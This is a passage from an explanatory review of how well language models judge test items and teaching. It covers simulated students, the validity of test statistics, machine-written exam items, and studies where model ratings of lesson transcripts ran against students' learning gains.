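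Combining three Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. The team picked these three because they had done well on the same items, which slightly inflates the figures. Averaging all ten models, which avoids this selection, gave 0.72 to 0.74.

Small details of the prompt affected the results. Giving simulated students a variety of first names raised Gemma 2 9B's correlations from 0.57–0.67 to 0.66–0.74. The team could not say whether the names made the class more realistic, activated stereotypes or simply made the prompts more varied.

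The method did much worse on a second dataset. On 150 British maths questions from the learning platform Eedi, Gemma 2 9B's simulated class had a correlation of only 0.31 and put 59% of pairs in the right order. The simulations were also poor at predicting which wrong answers pupils chose on the NAEP. The simulated class's most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model, compared with 25% to 33% for a wrong answer picked at random.

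A simulated class may have a much smaller advantage over a well-prompted judge than the NAEP results suggest. The simulated classes look far better than direct ratings, whose correlations on the NAEP items were close to zero for every model (0.01 to 0.15 for GPT-4o), but those correlations are unusually weak for a judge. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings of SAT maths items had a correlation of 0.55 with difficulty, and Smart had reached 0.389 on NAEP items with Gemini-Pro's comparisons.

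### Answering an item and judging it

Buhl, whose models answered the test items, suggests that models may become worse at predicting human performance as they become more powerful. This may not apply to models that judge items instead. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than Buhl's, judged medical licensing items and was among the best predictors of their difficulty.

Greater ability limits what a model's answers can reveal. Suppose that a model gets a share w of the items wrong, and that these are exactly the items students find hardest. Its answers still only divide the items into two groups. The rank correlation between this division and the items' difficulty is

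r = √(3 × w × (1 − w))

| Items the model gets wrong | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.17 |

In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5 got 5.4% of the USMLE items wrong, so the correlation between its answers and item difficulty could not have exceeded 0.39, even if it had missed exactly the hardest items. A judge doesn't have this limit, because it can rate one item at 20 and another at 60 even if it could easily answer both. When GPT-5 rated the difficulty of the same items, its correlation was 0.36, the highest of the 21 models.

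The medical study by Xiong and colleagues shows the same contrast within one model. Gemma 4's comparisons correlated with difficulty at 0.42 and 0.44 on the two exams, while its own right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.08 and 0.15. The probability it gave the correct option, a finer measure than right or wrong, was in between at 0.26 and 0.31.

Very weak models make poor simulated students because they may fail for reasons unrelated to what students find hard. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a useful simulated student has to be competent but still make enough mistakes for its results to distinguish between items.

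Combining many models' answers gets around the ceiling only in part. Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as a class and fitted a Rasch model to the answers. The table compares the resulting difficulties with the models' direct ratings, using rank correlations with students' results:

| Test | From the models' answers | Ratings, average model | Ratings, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
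| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The medical items were too easy for these models. At least 90% of the models solved 76% of the items, including 70% of the third that students found hardest. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers match human difficulty even less well than their ratings do. That is true for the best raters, but the average model's ratings matched human difficulty no better than the models' combined answers did.

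A model's ratings are also only weakly related to its own mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often a model rated an item it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right. The average was 56%, compared with 50% by chance, and GPT-5 reached 67%. The models saw the correct answer when they rated an item, which may have hidden how hard it was for them to find.

Ability can still help a judge, because a model has to understand an item to see why a distractor is tempting or how many steps a solution takes. But more capable models don't always judge better. Averaged over the four tests, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

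A capable model playing a weak student can often solve the item, so it also has to judge whether that student would miss it. Acquaye and colleagues' prompt even told the model to take the item's difficulty into account. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B played a student at the lowest level who wrote in the explanation that two times five times eight is 40, but still chose the correct option.

A role can improve predictions without producing a realistic student. Li and colleagues had each model rate the items four times, once with no role and once each as a weak, average and strong student. Averaging the four ratings raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, although the roles had barely changed how well it answered. They attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out.

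In QG-SMS, GPT-4o only has to predict which students would fail, so it doesn't have to suppress its own knowledge. The poor results of models told to answer as weak students are therefore not direct evidence against QG-SMS, and its success doesn't show that GPT-4o can answer like a weak student. To test whether the simulated students add anything, Nguyen and colleagues would need to compare QG-SMS with an ordinary judge that gets the same number of attempts, and check the predictions for each type of student against the answers of real students at that level.

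## Validity: what a disagreement between judge and statistics means

So far, a judge has been counted as wrong whenever its choice disagreed with the students' results. That is fair if the judge had to predict which item is harder or separates students better. But a test maker usually has to decide which item to keep, and the item with the better statistics is sometimes the wrong choice.

### Kinds of validity evidence

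The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint guidelines of three American professional associations, list five sources of validity evidence. One is the consequences of testing, such as whether a placement test puts pupils in classes that suit them. The other four bear more directly on the choice of items. For a physics test, they look like this:

| Evidence | What it should show | What a judge can supply | What takes student data |
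|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | The items cover the syllabus in sensible proportions | Most of it, by comparing the items with the syllabus | Very little |
| Response processes | Students use physics to find the answer, not clues in the wording | A guess at how students will reason | Response times, or students thinking aloud |
| Internal structure | The items measure the same ability, and do so in the same way for different groups | Only predictions | Discrimination, checks for differential item functioning |
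| Relations to other variables | Scores match other signs of knowing physics, such as lab work | Only predictions | Test scores and lab results for the same students |

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of what it should measure, or its scores can depend on something it should not measure. A judge with the syllabus can notice a missing topic, but a test maker usually needs to know how students answered to find out whether an irrelevant ability affects the scores.

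Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, treats validation as an argument with several steps. People who rely on a medical licensing exam, for example, assume that the examiners scored the answers correctly, that candidates would do about as well on similar items, and that people who do well on such items also treat patients well. Strong evidence for one step, such as high discrimination, can't make up for a gap in another.

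### A hard item with the wrong key

Suppose that a teacher marks option C as the key of a physics item by mistake, when the correct answer is B. A hundred students take the test, and the teacher divides them into a stronger and a weaker half:

| Option | Stronger 50 | Weaker 50 | Share of all students | Correlation with being in the stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (really correct) | 45 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
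| C (marked as the key) | 2 | 12 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

A judge that reads the item would probably call it fairly easy, which would look like a bad mistake because the recorded proportion correct is 0.14. The teacher would drop the item as far too hard if they went by the statistics.

The judge is right about the item, but the statistics reveal the error in the answer key. A negative correlation is a reason to check the key before doing anything else. Once the teacher corrects the key and rescores the same answers, the item has a proportion correct of 0.70 and a discrimination of 0.44, and it can stay in the test.

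A judge could also have caught the wrong key in advance by solving the item without seeing the key. A judge that is given the wrong key along with the item may accept that key as correct.

Rescoring helps only if one of the options is correct. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, by Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, gives an example of an item with no correct option, which GPT-4o wrote for fourth-graders. Three kilograms of apples cost 12 zlotys and two kilograms of pears cost 8, and pupils have to find the total cost of one kilogram of each. The answer is 8 zlotys, but the options are 4, 5, 6 and 10. Anyone who works out the answer can reject this item before pupils see it.

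### A long item that rewards fast readers

Suppose a physics item puts a simple question about boiling points inside a 300-word story about a mountain expedition. The test has a tight time limit, so fast readers do better on all of it. The story item may discriminate very well because it measures reading speed, the same irrelevant ability that the rest of the test measures.

To see how this works, treat reading speed and physics knowledge as unrelated, and suppose that the total score is a weighted sum of the two, with all three rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. An item's correlation with the total is then

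r(item, total) = w₁ × r(item, speed) + w₂ × r(item, physics)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of speed and physics in the total score. On the rushed test, let these be 0.8 and 0.6. With plenty of time, let them be 0.28 and 0.96.

| | Story item | Short item |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with reading speed | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correlation with physics knowledge | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination on the rushed test | 0.54 | 0.30 |
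| Discrimination with plenty of time | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Based on the rushed test's statistics, the teacher would keep the story item. A judge asked which item better tests physics should pick the short item, and in this case the teacher should follow the judge.

The judge can detect that the story is long, but not whether students ran out of time. To test the suspicion, the teacher could give some students more time or compare success on each item with marks for lab work. The right choice also depends on the purpose of the test, so the judge needs to be given that purpose. If the aim were to measure how quickly people take in technical texts, the story item would be better.

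### An essential item that nearly everyone gets right

A chemistry department tests new students on safety before they enter the lab. One question asks what to do first if acid splashes into someone's eye, and 97 out of 100 students correctly choose to rinse the eye with water.

Such an item can hardly have high discrimination. If the students who get an item right score half a standard deviation higher on the whole test than those who get it wrong, its discrimination is 0.5 × √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of students who answer it correctly. That is 0.25 for an item that half the students get right, but only 0.09 for the acid item. In *Assessing student learning in quantum computing*, the preferred proportion correct is generally between 0.3 and 0.9 and the target discrimination is at least 0.2, and the acid item meets neither criterion.

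A judge with a list of what students must know would keep the acid safety question. The department should keep it too, because the test has to establish that each student can work safely. The three students who got it wrong need more training before they work with acid. In a competition that only has to rank students, the statistics would be the better guide. They favor dropping the question, which takes up time and hardly changes the ranking.

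But an item on an essential topic may be easy because its options give the answer away, and a judge can spot this. For the Polish study, GPT-4o wrote an item that asks what is characteristic of living organisms. The options are respiration, reflection of light, formation of rocks and conduction of electricity.

Only testing students can show whether the item measures anything they learned in the course. If 60% can answer the acid item before the safety training and 97% can afterwards, the training probably worked. If 97% could already answer it before the training, the item may still be worth keeping as a check, but it can't show whether the training worked.

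### Teachers' ratings and pupils' results on TIMSS-style items

An's model judges scored machine-written SAT items that no student had answered. Three other studies gave machine-written items to real students, and two of them also collected human ratings.

The Polish study is a 2025 report for the IEA, which runs TIMSS, an international comparison of pupils' mathematics and science. Muszyński and colleagues first asked five experienced teachers in each subject to rate 80 items written by GPT-4o and 20 real TIMSS items. In autumn 2024, they tested 96 generated and 96 real items on 1,201 fourth-graders, and about 300 pupils answered each item.

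| | Maths, real | Maths, generated | Science, real | Science, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' ratings: suitable difficulty | 91% | 72–84% | 82% | 62–68% |
| Teachers' ratings: ready to use | 66% | 46–63% | 58% | 39–51% |
| Pupils' results: too easy or too hard | 2 of 47 | 14 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Pupils' results: low or negative discrimination | 3 of 47 | 5 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
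| Pupils' results: any statistical problem | 18 of 47 | 23 of 48 | 19 of 48 | 32 of 48 |

(The ranges cover four versions of the prompt, which contained between zero and five example items.)

On average, the generated items were weaker by both the teachers' judgments and the statistics. By both measures, the main faults were that many maths items were too easy and many science items were too hard.

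The report does not compare ratings with statistics item by item, and its design would make that difficult. Only 32 of the 96 generated items in the pupils' test came from the set the teachers had rated, and the researchers chose those 32 for their high ratings. GPT-4o wrote the other 64 later, and the researchers screened them only for faults and repetition. Pupils never saw the items with poor ratings, so the study cannot show whether those items would have had worse statistics.

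The report does allow a comparison between the teachers' favourites and the new items. Of the 32 favourites, 18 (56%) had at least one statistical problem, as did 37 of the 64 new items (58%), so high ratings made almost no difference overall. Three of the four generated items with negative discrimination were among the favourites.

The results differed by subject. In maths, 10 of the 16 favourites had a problem, compared with 13 of the 32 new items. In science, 8 of the 16 favourites had a problem, compared with 24 of the 32 new items, and far fewer of the favourites were too hard. Muszyński and colleagues take this as a sign that the teachers could judge difficulty. But only 2 of the 16 science favourites required pupils to write their own answers, compared with 14 of the 32 new items, and most of the items that proved too hard were of this kind. The format may therefore explain part of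 the teachers' apparent success.

The ratings were also inconsistent. Teachers chose from three verdicts on whether an item was ready to use, and two teachers gave the same verdict in only 55% of cases in maths and 45% in science.

### College exams that a model wrote and screened

In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini wrote and judged multiple-choice questions for 71 American college classes, with no human raters. It based the questions on each class's materials and labelled them good or bad until each class had 20 good ones. It then removed any that did not suit the course or whose answer it judged wrong, and kept the ten it rated hardest. For comparison, 20 statistics classes received questions from an official practice exam for AP Statistics, a college-level course for high-school students.

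The 1,208 students who took the machine-written exams got 60% of the questions right, compared with 39% for the 478 students who took the AP questions. Average discrimination on the two-parameter scale was 1.3 for the machine-written questions and 1.2 for the AP questions. The interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.25, so the two sets may discriminate equally well.

This is encouraging for machine-written exams, but we can learn little about the judge from it. No students answered the questions that o3-mini rejected, and those might have worked just as well. The results also include no item-by-item comparison between its difficulty ratings and the students' answers. The prompt specified exams on which an average student would score around 50%, but the exams were easier than that, even though o3-mini had kept only the questions it rated hardest.

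The study is not ideal for comparing individual items. The classes with machine-written exams had an average of 17 participants each, so many questions had very few answers. The 24 AP questions had about 200 answers each on average. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which may be one reason none of the machine-written questions had low discrimination, while 8% of the AP questions did.

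### A course test in Warsaw

The only study with an item-by-item comparison is by far the smallest. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course on language processing. Forty-five students answered the questions and rated each from one to five stars. The students gave an average of 3.8 stars, while two experts gave about 4.5.

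The students' average rating of a question correlated at 0.48 with its average score and at −0.24 with its discrimination. Students tended to give higher ratings to questions that more of them got right, but not to those that better separated stronger students from weaker ones. If the first correlation covers all 22 questions, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.75. The second correlation can cover only 17 questions, because everyone gave the same answer to the other five, and its interval of −0.65 to 0.27 includes zero.

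The discrimination values are also hard to trust. Wróblewska and colleagues report an average of 0.75 and conclude that the questions can match human-written ones. But the 17 values in their table average −0.13, and ten of them are negative. One of these questions has a discrimination of −0.42 and a difficulty of 9.26, which the paper describes as a question that almost no one got right. With a negative discrimination, however, the formula gives the opposite result for an average student:

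P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−0.42 × (0 − 9.26))) = 0.98

The same calculation gives an average student at least a 67% chance on each of the 17 questions, so the test was easy throughout.

The negative discrimination values may arise because the researchers fitted a single scale to the students' answers and star ratings together. A student's position on that scale probably reflects how generous their ratings were at least as much as what they knew. If so, a negative value mainly means that generous raters did slightly worse on the question. To find out whether the ratings predict discrimination, the researchers would have to fit the answers separately, preferably with many more students.

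### Writing flaws and students' results

Many of the checks a content judge can make are for whether an item follows the rules of good writing. Researchers often use a list of 19 flaws, including unclear questions, implausible distractors, negative wording and a correct answer noticeably longer than the rest. If such flaws strongly affected the statistics, a judge that spotted the flaws would also predict the statistics well.

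The effects are usually small. *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* reports an average proportion correct of 0.65 and a discrimination of 0.36 for 354 items without flaws. For 150 items with a flawed stem, the averages were 0.59 and 0.31. But discrimination varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.14. Suppose that a judge detects flawed stems perfectly and always prefers the item without one. If discrimination follows a normal distribution in both groups, the judge would pick the more discriminating item in

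Φ( (0.36 − 0.31) / √(0.17² + 0.14²) ) = 59%

of such pairs. That is better than guessing, but not by much.

Schmucker and Moore (2025), in *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, used a program to look for the 19 flaws in 7,126 science and maths questions from an online learning platform, and compared the flaws with the results of 448,000 students. The number of flaws was related to both difficulty and discrimination, mostly in the sciences. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), the flaws explained 21.6% of the variation in difficulty overall (equivalent to a correlation of 0.46) but only 3% in maths (0.17). When Schmucker and Moore used the flaws to find items that were too easy, about 80% of the items they flagged were easy, but they missed more than half of the easy ones.

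According to the same 2026 paper, fixing an item's flaw won't necessarily improve its statistics. Items on some topics may be harder and more likely to contain a certain flaw, and they would still be hard after a rewrite.

Moore, in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, suggests that simple counts hide the effects of flaws because different flaws work in opposite directions. A key that repeats a word from the stem can help students who don't know the subject, while an unclear question can cause students who do know it to answer wrongly. Moore tested this on 653 USMLE items, 365 Chinese primary-school maths items and the 212 questions from the Australian database course. Items with confusing wording took 14% to 29% longer to answer in all three collections. This is evidence about response processes, and it supports the idea that confusing wording makes students do extra work unrelated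 to the subject.

The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Neither flaws in general nor any of Moore's three types had a clear overall relationship with measured difficulty on the medical or maths items, so opposite effects can't be the whole explanation. In the database course, the number of flaws correlated with difficulty at 0.33, but Moore used the instructors' difficulty labels there instead of the students' results. Flawed questions may look harder to instructors than they are for students, or instructors may make more mistakes when they write hard questions.

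### What a large testing programme rejects

Testing programmes generally use both content review and student data, and an item that passes the early checks can still fail later. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, examined 52,759 English and maths items from American state tests. The programme had permanently rejected 34% of them, for reasons that included poor statistics, content problems and bias. It rejected 14% of all the items before any field test and the other 20% after students had answered them, so almost a quarter of the field-tested items were rejected.

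Not all of these late rejections were due to student data. Most of the rejected items that Maeda and Lu checked had no usable comment explaining the decision, and some rejections were unrelated to the item's content. Still, a judge that perfectly reproduced the early checks would have accepted all of these items.

Maeda and Lu then trained a model to predict the programme's final decisions from the text of the items. In about 80% of pairs of one rejected and one accepted item, the model would rate the rejected item as more likely to fail. This figure was higher in maths (86%) than in English (72%). The English items came without their reading passages, which may have made the task harder. The model also had trouble identifying items that the programme had rejected over bias, fairness or accessibility, and Maeda and Lu recommend that people keep reviewing items for these problems.

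## Judgements of teaching compared with students' learning gains

Tests exist to show what students have learned, so learning is what matters most to a school. A language model could help with learning by reading lesson transcripts and rating the teaching. Trained observers can quickly check these ratings, but a school also needs to know whether students learn more from the teachers the model rates highly.

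*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of teaching with observers' ratings and students' learning gains. The models read transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons. On average, they gave slightly higher ratings to teachers whose students gained less.

### Value-added measures

A class's scores at the end of the year reveal little about its teacher, because some classes start the year far ahead of others. A value-added measure therefore compares each student's score with the score that a statistical model predicts from the student's earlier results and circumstances:

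value added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

Suppose the model predicts scores of 52, 60, 71 and 77 for four students, and they actually get 55, 66, 70 and 82. The differences are 3, 6, −1 and 5, so the teacher's value added is the average, 3.25 points. A teacher whose students all score highly can still have a negative value added if the model predicted even higher scores.

Hardy and Kim used two such measures for each teacher and year. One came from the state's maths test, and the other came from a test that had no consequences for the students, which researchers had given for the original study.

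### What the models rated

The lessons come from a three-year project by the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, which filmed maths classes in four US school districts. Trained observers scored the videos with two established instruments. They used Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) to score the mathematics in the lesson every 7.5 minutes, on a scale from 1 to 3. They used the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) to score teaching in general every 15 minutes, on a scale from 1 to 7.

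The language models received transcripts of parts of these lessons and rated seven aspects of teaching on the same scales. For remediation, one of these aspects, the models were told to rate how well the teacher got to the root of a student's misunderstanding instead of only correcting the procedure. Each model rated the lessons with three prompts: a basic one, one with instructions to reason step by step, and one with extra details from the scoring guide.

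According to a summary in a Stanford research repository, *Knowledge without Wisdom* used a sample of 479 transcripts from 311 classrooms, and its models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LearnLM, a Google model for education. Much stronger models have appeared since.

The models rated one transcript at a time and never chose between two lessons. The researchers then checked whether the ratings put pairs of lessons in the same order as the observers or the value-added measures did.

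### Kendall's tau

The measure for this is Kendall's tau (τ), which counts the pairs that two orderings agree and disagree on. Here is an example with four lessons by different teachers:

| Lesson | Model's rating | Teacher's value added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | −0.05 |
| D | 1 | 0.02 |

Four lessons form six pairs. The model's ratings and the value-added scores agree on three of them (A over C, A over D and B over D). They disagree on two, because the model rated A above B and C above D. The model gave B and C the same rating, so that pair counts for neither side. The version of tau that allows for ties is

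τ = (agreeing − disagreeing) / √(pairs untied in one ordering × pairs untied in the other)

which gives (3 − 2) / √(5 × 6) = 0.18. A tau of 1 means that the orderings agree on every pair, and −1 that they disagree on every pair. If there are no ties, the share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of −0.15 would mean that the two orderings agree on 42.5% of pairs.

In the main analysis, Hardy and Kim corrected the figures for learning gains for noise by dividing each tau by the square root of the tau between the two value-added measures. If the tau between those measures were 0.25, for instance, the correction would double every result. The correction never changes a sign or the order of the models, but it makes all the associations look stronger than they are in the raw data.

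### Agreement with observers and with learning

The models' ratings were much more closely related to one another than to the observers' ratings. Each model's ratings of different aspects of teaching also tended to rise and fall together more than the observers' did. Hardy and Kim think this suggests that the models share a general idea of good teaching and apply it to whatever aspect the prompt names. As with the road haulage experts, this consistency is not evidence that the ratings are accurate.

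The main analysis covers four of the seven aspects: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, precise mathematical language and remediation. Models that agreed more with the observers did not predict learning gains better, and in many cases their judgements were more negatively associated with gains. Some smaller or older models agreed less with the observers but had judgements that matched learning gains slightly better. After reading examples of these models' errors, Hardy and Kim suspect that the models often ignored the scoring guide and relied on superficial features that happened to go with larger gains in this sample.

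Reasoning made no measurable difference. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better on either standard than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same base model. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not help either.

In a second analysis, Hardy and Kim adjusted the value-added measures for many other influences, such as the district, the make-up of the class and the time of year. These are the average associations between the models' ratings and the adjusted measures, for all seven aspects:

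| Aspect of teaching | Instrument | Average tau with learning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | CLASS | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
| Remediation of student errors | MQI | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Teacher's explanations | MQI | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| Precise mathematical language | MQI | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Positive classroom climate | CLASS | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
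| Instructional dialogue | CLASS | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | MQI | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |
| All seven | | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.11 |

All seven averages are negative, but they are not independent, because the same models rated lessons from the same teachers and their ratings of different aspects were closely related. If the sample happened to include several teachers with an unusual mix of style and results, they could have affected every row.

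### Why combining models made matters worse

Averaging several judges' ratings usually improves predictions, so Hardy and Kim tried combining models' ratings in two ways. In the first, they gave more weight to models that scored better on a test of teaching knowledge. For remediation, the typical tau with learning fell from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for these weighted groups. In the second, they kept only the lessons that all three models in a group had rated the same, and tau for behaviour management fell below −0.2.

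A simple formula shows how averaging can do this. Suppose that each model's ratings have a correlation of r with learning, and that any two models' ratings have a correlation of m with each other. The average of k models then has a correlation with learning of

r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × m) )

If each model's judgements have a correlation of r = −0.15 with learning gains and m = 0.5 with each other model's judgements, the average of three models has a correlation of −0.18 with learning gains, and the average of 16 has −0.21. Averaging reduces what is specific to each model and keeps what the models share, so if the shared part is negatively correlated with learning gains, the average has a stronger negative correlation than a single model.

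The result for unanimous groups is harder to interpret because the lessons on which three models agree may differ from the rest, which could account for part of the change. The weighted groups don't have this problem. Their results show that a model's knowledge about teaching, as measured by a benchmark, did not help it recognise teaching that led to larger gains.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt

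Hardy and Kim tested whether a school could solve the problem with a better model or prompt. They put ratings and value-added scores on a common scale, squared the difference between them, and worked out where the variation in this error came from. In the published version of their paper, they report that the choice of model, prompt or both reliably accounts for only 15% of the variation.

The other 85% is not an error that all models share. In the detailed results, the model alone accounts for 7% of the variation and the prompt alone for 2%. Specific combinations account for much more, with 19% coming from how a given model rated a given aspect of a given lesson and 14% from how a given model with a given prompt rated a given lesson. Another 24% is a remainder that includes random noise. Switching models would change many of these errors, but a school could not predict whether the new model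 would rate the next lesson more accurately.

The error shared by all models and prompts for a given lesson and aspect made up only 4% of the variation. This share rose to 12% when the researchers took into account whether each rating was too high or too low, so the models shared the direction of their errors more than the size. Some estimates are very rough because the analysis covers only three prompts and four aspects. For example, the interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%.

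Hardy and Kim suggest that the shared errors come from the models' training on internet text, which contains almost no real conversations from primary-school classrooms. That is plausible, but their study can't confirm it because they did not compare models with different training data.

### Noise in the value-added measures

Value-added measures are imprecise. Hardy and Kim cite research that found them about as stable from year to year as the results of professional baseball pitchers. The measures used here also cover a whole school year, while each transcript covers only a few minutes of one lesson. Even perfect ratings of those minutes would correlate only weakly with the teacher's value added.

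Random noise pulls associations towards zero, so it is a poor explanation for the negative associations between the models' ratings and students' learning gains. A systematic bias could produce them. If the models gave higher ratings to a teaching style that was common in a district with small gains, their ratings would be negatively associated with learning even if the style did no harm. The associations remained negative after adjustments for district, grade and class, which makes this explanation less likely.

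But Hardy and Kim's adjustments for each teacher's knowledge of mathematics and of common student misconceptions may also have removed part of the effect of good teaching. Such knowledge presumably helps students largely by improving the teaching, for example through better explanations. If a model judged teaching more favourably because of those explanations, the adjustments would lower the measured association between its judgements and students' learning gains. This can't fully explain the negative associations, because the main analysis also found many without these adjustments.

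Value added also covers only what the maths tests measure. A warm classroom may make children happier at school or more willing to ask for help without raising that year's test scores. A negative association for positive climate is therefore weaker evidence of a bad judgement than one for explanations or remediation.

### Observers and learning

The observers' own ratings were only weakly related to learning, with taus between 0.03 and 0.14 in the main analysis. Hardy and Kim also cite a large 2012 study in which observers' ratings correlated with value added at 0.09 for MQI and 0.18 for CLASS, even after the researchers had combined many ratings.

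In a separate set of checks, the observers' tau was only 0.02 for two of the four aspects, instructional dialogue and remediation. On remediation, lessons in the top quarter of the observers' ratings did not have clearly higher value added than those in the bottom quarter. A model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would also have had an association close to zero.

It is therefore unsurprising that closer agreement with observers did not lead to closer agreement with students' learning gains. The negative associations are more surprising, because the observers' associations were small but positive.

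The negative result on remediation may have arisen because teachers can only respond to mistakes that students make, so a class that struggles all year gives its teacher more opportunities to earn a high rating. But the observers used the same criteria and their ratings showed no negative association. For this explanation to hold, the models must have given more weight to such episodes than the observers did.

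### What a transcript leaves out

The observers saw the lesson, whereas the models had only the transcript. This may affect ratings of behaviour management most. In a well-run class, a teacher can stop a disturbance with a look, which a transcript doesn't record, while another teacher's repeated reminders fill several lines. A model could mistake those reminders for active management. This might help to explain why behaviour management has the most negative figure in the table, although the study did not test this explanation.

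Some researchers now give models audio and video as well. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) describes several such systems, whose developers checked them against human ratings. Those checks can show whether adding audio and video brings a model's ratings closer to those of human observers, but not whether it makes them better predictors of students' learning gains.

Missing pictures and sound can't explain all the negative results, because models with special training have done better with transcripts alone.

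### Models trained on observers' ratings

In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) used the same project's data to train much smaller models for this one purpose. The full collection contains 779,107 ratings of 1,762 lessons by 317 teachers. Hardy's models first turn each sentence a teacher says into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A network then processes these lists in order and predicts the observers' ratings for all 25 aspects in the two instruments. The 25 predictions share most of the network, so it has to learn features useful for judging teaching in general.

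The best versions reached correlations above 0.65 with the observers on CLASS. On MQI, they agreed with the observers more closely than the average observer agreed with the others.

Hardy then used canonical correlation to compare the models' ratings with several value-added measures at once. This method finds the weighted combination of the 25 ratings and the weighted combination of the value-added measures that correlate most strongly with each other. For whole lessons, the correlations ranged from about 0.24 to 0.36. They tended to be higher for trained models that agreed more with the observers, whereas the general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern.

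The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, though. A canonical correlation can't be negative, because the method can give ratings negative weights. If all of a model's ratings were negatively associated with learning, the result would still be positive. The weights are also fitted to the data to make the correlation as high as possible. With ordinary correlations, 25 ratings unrelated to learning would still reach about √(25/n) by chance with n lessons, which is 0.29 for 300 lessons and 0.13 for 1,600. Hardy's version uses Kendall's tau, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a value of 0.3 may be less impressive than it looks.

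The increase during training is better evidence than the level, because the number of ratings stayed the same. It suggests the models were learning something about teaching that also matters for students' results.

The results for single aspects were weaker, with most taus between about −0.05 and 0.15, close to the observers' own. For some aspects, the association with learning fell as further training made the models better at predicting the observers' ratings. Hardy suggests that the models first learned general features of good teaching and later began to fit the quirks of individual ratings. Perfect agreement with experts may therefore be the wrong goal for a tool meant to predict learning.

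Hardy and Kim included trained models of this kind in their comparison to check that the task was possible with transcripts alone. The contrast suggests that the general-purpose models failed partly because of how they interpreted the text. But both studies use data from the same project and share an author, and all the lessons are in maths and from two grades. The only other large collection with both observers' ratings and value-added measures is not public, so an independent check is difficult. Hardy also warns against using the results to justify rating teachers with general-purpose chatbots, and considers even the trained models unready for important decisions.

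### Tutoring and measured learning

When a language model teaches students itself, researchers can test them afterwards. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews studies of conversational tutors up to August 2026. It concludes that these tutors can improve learning, but that high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that a particular tutor does.

Measured learning gains also depend on the kind of test. A student who has just practised a type of problem with a tutor may solve the next one easily but fail a similar problem a month later, or one that requires the same idea in a new setting. The review treats immediate tests, delayed tests and tests on unpractised material as evidence for different claims. It does not combine the studies into one average effect because they differ too much in their students, subjects, length and tests.
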